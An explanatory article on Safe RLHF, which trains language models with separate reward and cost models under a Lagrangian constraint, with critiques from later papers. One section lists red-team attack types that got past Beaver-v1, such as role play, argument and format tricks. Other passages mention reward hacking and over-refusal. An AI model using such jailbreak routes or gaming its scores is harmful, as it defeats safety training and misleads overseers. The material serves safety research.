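# Safe RLHF: training language models with separate reward and cost models

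## The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and data that label them separately

Safe RLHF is a method for fine-tuning large language models to do what people ask while seldom producing anything harmful. A group at Peking University released it as a preprint in October 2023, and the the machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper, *Safe RLHF*, in 2024 (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The method asks human annotators about helpfulness and harm separately, trains one scoring model on each set of answers, then fine-tunes the language model to increase helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues ran the procedure three times in a row on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and named the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

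### How RLHF works

Safe RLHF modifies a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a model that already follows instructions fairly well because its developers have trained it on example answers. For Safe RLHF, that model was Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model after training on 52,000 instructions with answers. The developers then have the model produce two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Two responses, together with the person's judgment, make a preference pair.

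A pile of verdicts can't train a model directly, so the next step turns them into a score. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, R. To connect numbers with choices, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)). A pair's loss is 0.31 if the network gave the right order a 73% probability, and 1.31 if it gave the wrong order that probability.

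The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. That hardly matters for helpfulness, but for harm one would like a line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, which rankings alone don't provide.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the tokens (word fragments) that led to better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. PPO also caps the gain from changing a token's probability in any one update. In the Safe RLHF runs, this gain stops growing once the probability has changed by about 10%.

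The KL penalty further restrains the policy. At every token, the training code compares the token's probability under the policy with its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and subtracts the logarithm of their ratio, times a constant, from the reward. With the constant of 0.1 that Dai and colleagues used, doubling a token's probability lowers the reward by about 0.07. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy can keep raising its score long after people would have stopped liking the text. When Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) removed the penalty from some small training runs in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, their separate measure of text quality first rose with the reward and then fell. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement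 Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

### Where one ranking has to mix two judgements

All of this assumes that "which is better?" has an answer. Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. Response A declines and mentions that this is illegal. Response B begins to explain how, starting with careful planning and patience. Response B is more helpful because it is more complete and better organised, but A is clearly better on harm.

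An annotator who can give only one verdict has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness on the spot. In the paper's diagram of ordinary RLHF, the refusal wins, which is surely what most people would want. But the resulting data point records only that the refusal was preferred, not that the other response was the fuller answer or how much harm it took to outweigh that. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to score refusals highly as easily as it could learn to score dangerous instructions poorly, and a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Milder requests make the problem worse, because two sensible annotators can agree on how useful and how risky a response is and still disagree about which should matter more.

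With separate questions, annotators comparing the same two responses prefer B for helpfulness and A for harmlessness, and they also label each response as safe or unsafe. Developers still have to decide how much harm is too much, but they can set that limit in the training objective, where they can see and change it, rather than leaving it to thousands of individual judgments.

### Earlier and concurrent attempts

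Anthropic had already collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the assistant of Bai and colleagues. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes how workers picked either the more helpful or the more harmless response, depending on their task. For harmlessness, they also had to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to draw out something harmful. Workers therefore judged each pair of responses on only one of the two qualities, using prompts chosen for that purpose. Anthropic then trained its "HH" models on both sets of data. A developer who pools data this way must choose how much of each kind to include, and that choice affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

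Other groups kept separate models as well as separate data. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue system from 2022, had a preference model and a rule model that estimated whether a response broke any of a list of written rules. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Moskovitz and colleagues count Sparrow among the systems that use a fixed combination of reward models. Dai and colleagues object to all such systems, including Llama 2, because someone has to adjust the weights by hand, and weights that suit one application may not suit another.

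Moskovitz and colleagues published their own answer to that complaint in the same month as Safe RLHF. They give each reward model a target value, the point past which more reward no longer means better text. Each reward model also gets a weight, a Lagrange multiplier, which is updated during training. In the basic version, the weight rises while the policy is below the target and falls once the policy has passed it. Safe RLHF also uses a Lagrange multiplier, so the claim by Dai and colleagues to be the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning (the study of maximising reward under constraints) is fairly narrow.

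The two projects applied this approach to different problems. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to predict the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real next line (the METEOR score), and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. Neither reward measured harm. Their method adjusts the weights automatically, but the researchers still had to find the targets. They did so by checking against a ground-truth score, first by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs and later by searching within a single run. That score was an average of other automatic text measures. Safe RLHF also requires the developer to set a limit, but its annotators label which responses are unsafe, which gives the developer an obvious starting point.

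### What the annotators did

The annotation scheme has two stages. In the first, an annotator reads a prompt and response together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and misinformation about ethics, laws or safety. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Because the annotator judges the two together, a harmful question can be part of a safe pair if the response defuses it.

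In the second stage, the annotator sees several responses to one prompt and ranks them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six responses, giving 3 to 15 pairs. The scheme comes from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, a dataset paper by largely the same group. They give an accurate recipe for methamphetamine as an example of a response that is both helpful and extremely harmful. They also required every safe response to rank above every unsafe one on harmlessness. They noticed that a response flagged in several harm categories was not necessarily worse than one flagged in a single category, so counting categories would have been a poor substitute for the harmlessness ranking.

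Dai and colleagues considered Amazon MTurk and Upwork but hired annotators through a local annotation firm, because they wanted closer oversight and face-to-face meetings. About 200 candidates took a test graded against the researchers' answer key, and the 70 who stayed had reached at least 90% accuracy. The firm's quality team reviewed each finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. They did not aim for full agreement, partly because of the cost and partly because it would have imposed their own biases on the data. Each round took about two weeks of labelling and one week of checking, and annotation cost around $70,000 in total.

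In early consultations, the researchers learned that annotators could find the "artificially decoupled" dimensions of helpfulness and harmlessness hard to grasp, and they wrote two guides with examples. Judgments of harm may still affect the helpfulness rankings. In a published sample from a later dataset by the group, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response suggests an intermediary and a non-disclosure agreement; the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The second response ranked higher on harmlessness, as it should, but also on helpfulness. The bribery advice may just have been bad, or annotators may have ranked it lower on helpfulness because they disapproved of it.

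### Does separating the questions make annotators more consistent?

To test the value of separate labels, Dai and colleagues had annotators rank responses from the first round again, this time by a single overall preference. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the single ranking, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when these were ranked separately. Random choices would agree half the time, so agreement on the single ranking was about 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 38% for helpfulness and 33% for safety.

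This is decent evidence that these annotators could answer the separate questions more consistently for these responses. However, the paper gives no sample sizes or error margins for the three rates, and the rules of the task may account for part of the safety figure. If the BeaverTails rule applied here too, the first-stage label had already fixed the order of any pair with one safe and one unsafe response. About 15% of first-round pairs were like this.

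The larger dataset gives more reason for caution. In the full BeaverTails release, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, with the two questions fully separated. Those figures sit right next to the 61.65% for a single ranking. The data differ, so this doesn't refute the first comparison, but the benefit looks less dependable than one experiment suggests. (The plain safe/unsafe label did much better, at 81.68%.)

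Dai and colleagues mention a second sign of improvement. When the researchers inspected the rankings, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the single ones. This is weak evidence, because they also sent back batches with less than 90% approval.

Even when people agree perfectly on how helpful and how harmful a response is, that agreement doesn't determine how to balance the two when they conflict. Only training can show whether separate labels lead to a better model, so Dai and colleagues trained a model on the single rankings for comparison.

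### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

The group has released two large datasets that other researchers now use, and neither is simply the data behind the Beaver models.

BeaverTails, released in 2023, has a smaller and a larger version. The smaller has 30,207 prompt-and-response pairs built on 7,774 prompts, with 30,144 comparisons for each of the two questions. The larger has 361,903 comparisons per question and 333,963 safety labels, which cover 99,734 distinct prompt-and-response pairs on 16,851 prompts. Each of these pairs was labelled by 3.34 people on average. The prompts are mostly short, provocative questions that people had written to attack chatbots. Many come from Anthropic's public red-teaming data, and Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each conversation. For the smaller version, Alpaca-7B generated the responses at a high randomness setting. Somewhat more than half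 of the labels in both versions are "unsafe". The researchers acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds and that the data contain few examples of child abuse and animal abuse.

The second dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 labelled prompt-and-response pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote most of the prompts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned wrote 63.6%, and WizardLM-30B, an "uncensored" model, wrote 14.0%. The researchers gave these models sample questions for each type of harm and asked for new ones in order of increasing severity. Three smaller Llama-family models wrote the responses, which the researchers filtered to remove garbled text and near-duplicates.

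The list of harm categories grew from 14 to 19. It now has separate categories for cybercrime, copyright, human trafficking and threats to national security, but no longer for self-harm or child abuse. Each unsafe response also now has a severity level. A person can recover from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm calls for the authorities or professionals, and severe harm needs a national or international response. In the conference version of *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) classified 72.5% of the unsafe responses as moderate, so in practice the scale mostly separates the mildest and most severe cases from the rest.

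The group also added GPT-4 to the labeling process because human labels had stayed inconsistent even after annotators had extensive training. GPT-4 now proposes a label with an analysis, a person makes the final decision, and GPT-4 does the first quality check. The researchers credit this process with more consistent labels, and their annotators agree with GPT-4 82.3% of the time. Some of that consistency is bound to come from annotators reading the same suggestion first, which is a reason not to compare it directly with the older agreement rates.

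PKU-SafeRLHF also includes single overall rankings of the same responses, so others can repeat the comparison between training on one overall ranking and training on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the group's own test, policies trained on the separate rankings beat their starting models on helpfulness in 87.3% to 87.8% of comparisons, against 81.4% to 84.3% for policies trained on the single ranking. On harmlessness, the separate rankings' advantage was only 0.4 points for the oldest model (86.5% against 86.1%) but more than five points for the two newer ones. The policies trained on the single ranking used ordinary RLHF and the others used Safe RLHF, so the test can't show how much the labels alone contributed.

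The Beaver models' training data differs from both released datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF came later and includes responses from Llama 3 models, which did not exist when the Beaver models were trained. BeaverTails is closer. Reward and cost models trained on its smaller release match the first-round Safe RLHF models to two decimal places on two accuracy measures, which suggests that much of the data is the same. For the later rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new responses from the newest model each time and wrote new attacks on it. This table shows what each round used, with those attacks listed as red-team prompts. The totals are sums of the paper's counts.

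| Round | Prompts | Red-team prompts | Response pairs | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,318 | 0 | 31,335 | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 |
| 2 | 4,893 | 464 | 30,523 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 |
| 3 | 5,550 | 636 | 33,300 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 |

In the first round, both responses were unsafe in 44% of the pairs. By the third round, this had fallen to 6%, even though researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses. Only about one pair in six still contained an unsafe response that the cost model could learn from.

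## How the reward model, the cost model and the constraint work together

Safe RLHF trains the reward model on the annotators' helpfulness rankings, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss. It trains the cost model on their harmlessness rankings and safety labels. Both models start from LLaMA-7B, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

### Giving the cost model a zero

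Call the more harmful response of a pair y_w and the less harmful one y_l. Let s be +1 for a response with an "unsafe" label and −1 for one with a "safe" label. The cost model's loss on the pair is

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

The first term is the usual ranking loss, except that the "winner" is the more harmful response. The other two terms are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. Dai and colleagues point out that these terms are also Bradley-Terry comparisons, each against an imaginary response with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. An unsafe response should rank as more harmful than the borderline one, and the model gives that outcome a probability of σ(C − 0). A safe response should rank as less harmful, with probability σ(0 − C). Nobody has to write the borderline response,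 because the safety label already gives the result of the comparison.

An example with invented numbers shows what the extra label terms do. Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The ranking term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, so the loss is 0.49. Now add 3 to both costs. The ranking term stays the same, but the safe response now has a cost of 2, and the loss rises to 2.18. With the ranking term alone, both sets of costs would have the same loss, so a limit of zero would mean very little.

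As a test, Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. It ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but the sign of its score matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. This is barely better than calling every response unsafe, since about 51% of the responses in that round's pairs were. Adding the label terms raised accuracy on safety labels to 95.62% and also improved accuracy on rankings.

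| Round | Reward model, rankings | Cost model, rankings | Cost model, safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.13% | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | 75.73% | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | 77.32% | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The label accuracies for later rounds are weaker than they look. By the third round, about 89% of the responses in the pairs were safe. If the test data had the same mix, labeling every response safe would have been about 89% accurate, compared with the cost model's 85.88%. That rule would be useless for training because it would never identify an unsafe response. But the cost model's threshold at zero probably separated safe from unsafe responses much less clearly in the later rounds than in the first.

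### Can ranking push a safe response above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the cost model's loss has a structural flaw. When annotators compare two safe responses, the ranking term raises the cost of the slightly worse one. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of labels, since five responses have five labels but ten possible pairs. With enough comparisons, they say, the ranking term outweighs the label and the safe response gets a positive cost.

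In their example, the safer response's cost is fixed at −0.9, and the other response's cost is chosen to minimise the loss. The loss includes classification terms, but only five of them to ten ranking terms. At that ratio, the minimising cost is about 0.1, which is above zero and therefore on the unsafe side.

The published Safe RLHF loss doesn't have that ratio, because it adds a label term for each response every time it adds a ranking term. Ten comparisons of these two responses would therefore add ten label terms for the less safe one. With equal numbers of the two terms, the loss is lowest when the less safe response has a cost of −0.45, halfway between the safer response's cost and zero, and more comparisons don't change that. So the example isn't a valid argument against the published loss. A milder concern remains, because the ranking term does pull the less safe response's cost towards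 zero, and ordinary prediction error can easily put a cost above zero when it should be just below.

Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words in harmless text. In one case, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the response said to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored that response as unsafe. They also had a Safe RLHF policy answer 1,000 prompts. The cost model rated only 94 of the answers safe, while human experts judged at least 714 safe.

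Their replacement is a classifier that scores responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They trained it by fine-tuning the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labelled prompt-and-response pairs, without any rankings. It passed 786 of the same 1,000 answers, and the experts agreed on 714. On XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, the classifier scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's responses, while the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07.

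Those 2,500 pairs deliberately included harmless responses with sensitive words in them, so the improvement may come mostly from the data rather than from dropping the rankings. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, the resulting policy improved much less on harmlessness than the one trained with the full cost model. Their explanation is that the labels supply the threshold and the rankings supply a direction for improvement.

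### From two scores to one training signal

Ideally, the policy would earn the highest possible average reward while every response to every prompt had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't readily enforce this, partly because a language model gives some probability to a huge number of responses that it will almost never produce. Dai and colleagues therefore put the limit on the average:

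maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0, where J_R = average reward and J_C = average cost + d

The developer chooses d, which sets how far below zero the average cost must be. It was 0 in the first round and 3 in the other two, so the later policies had to reach an average cost of −3 or lower.

The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint:

min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R + λ · J_C]

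To see why this is equivalent, suppose a policy breaks the limit. J_C is then positive, so raising λ can make the whole expression arbitrarily large, and that policy can't be the minimum. If the policy meets the limit, the λ that maximises the expression makes the penalty zero, leaving only −J_R to minimise.

In practice, the training code alternates between improving the policy a little and adjusting λ a little. PPO estimates separately how much each token contributed to reward and to cost, then combines the two into one loss and divides it by 1 + λ. Leaving out the KL penalty, the signal for a whole response is roughly

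(R − λ · C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing the combined reward and cost signal by 1 + λ keeps the policy's updates from growing with λ. Reward and cost have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4. Dai and colleagues also split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost, so its total strength in the combined signal is half the nominal constant for any λ. Another term in the loss keeps training the policy on Alpaca's example answers.

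In an invented example, the model can respond to a dangerous question with either an unsafe answer, which has reward 4 and cost 2, or a refusal, which has reward −1 and cost −6.

| λ | Unsafe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.17 |

At λ = 1, training favours the refusal. At λ = 0.2, it favours the unsafe answer by a wide margin, and the two tie at λ = 0.625. Each response's reward and cost scores are the same in all three cases, so only the value of λ determines which response training favours.

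The rule for moving λ is

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C

where k counts the updates and α is a step size. The code estimates J_C from a moving average of recent costs, and updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero. Suppose d = 3 and the average cost is −1. The average response is on the safe side of zero, but J_C is 2, so the policy is still breaking the limit. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes about 1.08. The same violation would move a λ of 0.2 only to about 0.203, because the step is proportional to λ itself. After a long stretch within the limit, λ can therefore be slow to recover.

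### Very safe answers can pay for unsafe ones

A limit on the average cost does not restrict how harm is spread across responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is clearly unsafe. A stricter limit of −3 would rule out this pair but allow costs of −11 and 5.

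Extreme safety scores make this worse because they add so little safety. Going by the cost model's label terms, a cost of −4 already means a 98% chance that the response is safe. Going from −4 to −10 adds less than two percentage points, which no user would notice. Yet of the two, only a cost of −10 can offset the answer with a cost of 5.

Peng and colleagues tested for the effect by training Alpaca-7B on sets of prompts where its average cost began above, near or below the limit. On the set where it began below the limit, nearly half the responses were unsafe, and Safe RLHF did little to reduce that share. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with a few under their own method, rectified policy optimization (RePO).

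RePO replaces the cost C in the penalty with max(C, 0). Costs of −10 and 5 now count as 0 and 5, so the safe answer adds nothing to the penalty. Safe responses affect the policy only through their reward, while unsafe ones affect it through the same mixture of reward and cost as in Safe RLHF. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response, and it never falls. In theory, this is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. In the experiments, Peng and colleagues capped λ to keep it manageable, so unsafe responses became rarer but didn't disappear.

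| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

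Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B in this table, illustrates the problem. Its average cost was −12.50, far below its limit of zero, yet the same cost model scored more than 9% of its responses as unsafe. The comparison with RePO is weaker here because Beaver-v1 came from only the first of three rounds, and Peng and colleagues downloaded it instead of training it under matching conditions. They trained both versions of Llama 3.2-3B themselves, so that comparison is the better test. The GPT-4o column is a useful check because the reward and cost models that scored the responses were also used to guide the training. It covers a different and mostly more hostile set of prompts, and RePO leads by more than 20 points on both models.

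(The cost model's 90.58% is also wildly different from the 94 in 1,000 that Pandit and colleagues reported for a Safe RLHF policy. The prompts differed, which may account for some of the gap, but it's a warning against relying on any one percentage from this model.)

Even the average cost is only an estimate from a sample of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses that uncertainty with a method called HC-RLHF. During training, the method adds a margin to the average cost, and the margin grows with the spread of the costs. It then tests the finished policy on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on the policy's average cost is within the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

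The chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit is provably no more than a figure the developer chooses, provided the sample average is normally distributed and users' prompts resemble the test prompts. With that figure set at 10%, there were no failures in 30 trials. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would get through 30 trials without a failure only about 4% of the time.

But the guarantee still concerns an average, so some responses can be unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms. As the test by Dai and colleagues showed, zero on such a scale may have almost no connection with what people call safe, so one can be 90% confident that the average score is below zero without knowing much about how many responses are harmful.

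### Why λ and the policy can chase each other

λ adjusts to the policy's recent average cost, and the policy adjusts to the current λ. A high λ pushes the policy toward safer responses, so average cost drops below the limit and λ starts to fall. The policy then produces riskier responses, average cost climbs past the limit, and λ rises again. These swings may die down, but they can also continue or grow.

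*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the danger with a problem that can be solved by hand. In its smallest version, one player changes x to increase x · y while the other changes y to decrease it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral away from that point, getting about 0.5% further from it with each step. In Safe RLHF, the KL penalty helps steady the policy, but nothing comparable steadies the multiplier λ.

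For standard methods of this kind, convergence proofs usually cover the average of all the policies produced during training. That average may be close to the best solution even while the individual policies keep circling it. The proofs are therefore of limited use to a developer, who normally releases the last policy. Averaging the weights of large neural networks doesn't solve this, because it isn't the same as averaging their behaviour.

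One solution is to keep λ constant, as Pandit and colleagues do in addition to replacing the cost model. They train on J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0), so the penalty applies only while average cost is over the limit. They prove that for any chosen ε, a large enough λ ensures that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, they say λ must be at least R_max/ε. Their proof relies on the unstated assumption that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, the same argument works but requires λ to be at least 2R_max/ε.

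In practice they chose λ by trial. A value of 30 kept all the responses they plotted on the safe side but made them considerably less helpful. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, with ties counted as half, their final policy beat Safe RLHF 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. These gains are modest, and since the policy also used the new cost model, it is unclear how much the fixed penalty contributed. The penalty still limits only the average, so it does not prevent safety compensation.

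Li, Ju and Shroff keep λ adjustable but update it using a prediction of how its gradient will change. This gradient depends on how far the policy is from the limit. The ordinary update uses only the current gradient, while the "optimistic" update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the gradient was 2 at the last step and is 1 now, the ordinary update would keep raising λ, but the optimistic one uses 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and leaves λ unchanged, on the assumption that the violation will keep shrinking. This removes much of the overshoot that keeps the cycle going.

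At each step of the full method, the policy and λ each get a provisional update, computed from the other's previous provisional value. Each then gets its actual update, computed from the other's new provisional value. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and the last λ converge to the optimum, with a bound on the remaining error that shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof requires that some policy can keep the cost strictly below the limit, that rewards are bounded, and that the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability. It also treats the policy as a table of probabilities that training can set freely. A neural network's parameters tie those probabilities together, and for this case they prove only that training ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

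They also tested the look-ahead on Alpaca-7B with the released Beaver-v1 reward and cost models, applying it only to λ and training the policy with ordinary PPO. The optimistic version finished with higher reward and lower cost than the standard one. But they had chosen step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one used for the Beaver models, and the step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 for those models. The experiment shows that looking ahead helps when training is close to breaking down, but it isn't evidence that the original Beaver runs were close to that point.

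## What three rounds of training achieved, and how strong the evidence is

In each round of Safe RLHF, the researchers collected labels on their latest model's responses, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy again. Alpaca-7B wrote the responses for the first round, Beaver-v1 for the second and Beaver-v2 for the third. The KL penalty in each round measured distance from the model that began that round, so Beaver-v3 could end up further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have allowed.

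Each new round needs new labels because a scoring model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on. Dai and colleagues warn that training for too long against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, where the scores rise but the responses don't improve. Training took 10 to 20 hours per round on a server with eight GPUs, much less than the three weeks of labelling and checking.

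### How the prompts changed

The share of pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell from 44% to 6% over the three rounds, but the researchers also changed the mix of prompts each time, so the fall is not a direct measure of progress.

| Round | Unrelated to safety | Safety-related, solved | Safety-related, unsolved | Red-team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,448 | 379 | 3,491 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,480 | 1,449 | 1,500 | 464 |
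| 3 | 1,501 | 2,471 | 942 | 636 |

"Solved" presumably means that the current model already handled the prompt safely. Unsolved prompts made up 66% of the first round and 17% of the third, so some of the fall in unsafe pairs comes from easier prompts. Still, the researchers could hardly have found so many solved prompts if the model hadn't improved. The third-round pairs came from Beaver-v2, so they don't measure how safe Beaver-v3 is.

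The researchers sorted their successful red-team attacks into four types. In one, the model refuses but gives harmful information anyway. When someone asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, compared knives with guns, and declined again. In the other three, the attacker asks the model to play a role, argue for something harmful, or follow a fixed format. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that judged officials by their race, although a direct request for such a judgement would have failed.

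### How Beaver-v3 compares with Alpaca-7B

For the main test, human annotators and GPT-4 compared two models' responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads by D points should win this share of comparisons:

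1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In GPT-4's comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 244.91 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 80%, from 1/(1 + 10^(−244.91/400)).

| Quality | Judge | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | Human | 363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |
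| Harmlessness | Human | 237.98 | 80% |

Annotators also labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. This drop is large enough to explain most of the harmlessness score. On about half of the prompts, only Alpaca-7B's response was harmful. If Beaver-v3 won all of those comparisons and half of the rest, it would win about 75% overall, which isn't far below the 80% in the table.

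For faster evaluation, the researchers also trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. By these models' scores, the first two rounds mostly reduced harm, and the third mostly raised reward while keeping harm low. The unified cost model gets about 14% of safety labels wrong, so its scores can show a general shift but can't confirm a harm rate as low as 2.45%.

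### What the simpler versions showed

Dai and colleagues trained several simpler versions to test which parts of the method mattered. One used ordinary RLHF on the single overall rankings of the first-round responses. It became noticeably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than Safe RLHF's. That fits the idea that a single ranking hides information about harm. But this version differed from Safe RLHF in both its labels and its training objective, as in the group's later test on PKU-SafeRLHF, so the result can't show which caused the smaller gain.

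The second version used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, and the missing rankings may not be the only reason it was weak on harmlessness. Its limit may also have been easier to meet, because an average of zero on the classifier's scale needn't be as strict as an average of zero on the cost model's. If so, λ would have fallen sooner.

The third test replaced the adaptive λ with fixed weighting, which trains the policy on R − ν · C for a constant ν. Dai and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest values produced models that gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these improved less than the Safe RLHF model. The researchers conclude that adjusting the balance during training works better than fixing it in advance.

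### Could a fixed weight have done as well?

In theory, the right fixed weight should do exactly as well. Write the constrained problem with the KL penalty included, where β is the penalty's constant:

maximise average R − β · KL, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, analyse this problem under the assumption that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit. "Strong duality" then holds, which means that there is a weight λ* at which the solution of the constrained problem also maximises average R − λ* · C − β · KL, with no constraint at all. That solution has a simple form:

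π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R − λ* · C) / β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving response y to prompt x. The new policy multiplies that probability by a factor that grows with the response's combined score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Only one policy satisfies this formula, so a perfectly optimised run with the weight fixed at λ* would produce the same model as the constrained run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from Safe RLHF's formulation and likewise reduces the search over all policies to a search for one number.

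The difficulty is finding that number. Take the invented example from the discussion of λ, in which an unsafe answer has reward 4 and cost 2 and a refusal has reward −1 and cost −6. Suppose that the starting model gives each response half the time, that β is 0.1, and that average cost must not exceed zero. The best permitted policy gives the unsafe answer 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0. With no KL penalty, a fixed weight couldn't pick out that mixture. One response would win outright at every weight except 0.625, where all mixtures would tie. With the penalty, each weight gives a definite mixture:

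| Fixed weight | Unsafe answers | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 3.40 | 1.05 |
| 0.6113 | 75% | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.65 | 12% | −0.40 | −5.05 |
| 1 | Under 0.1% | −1.00 | −6.00 |

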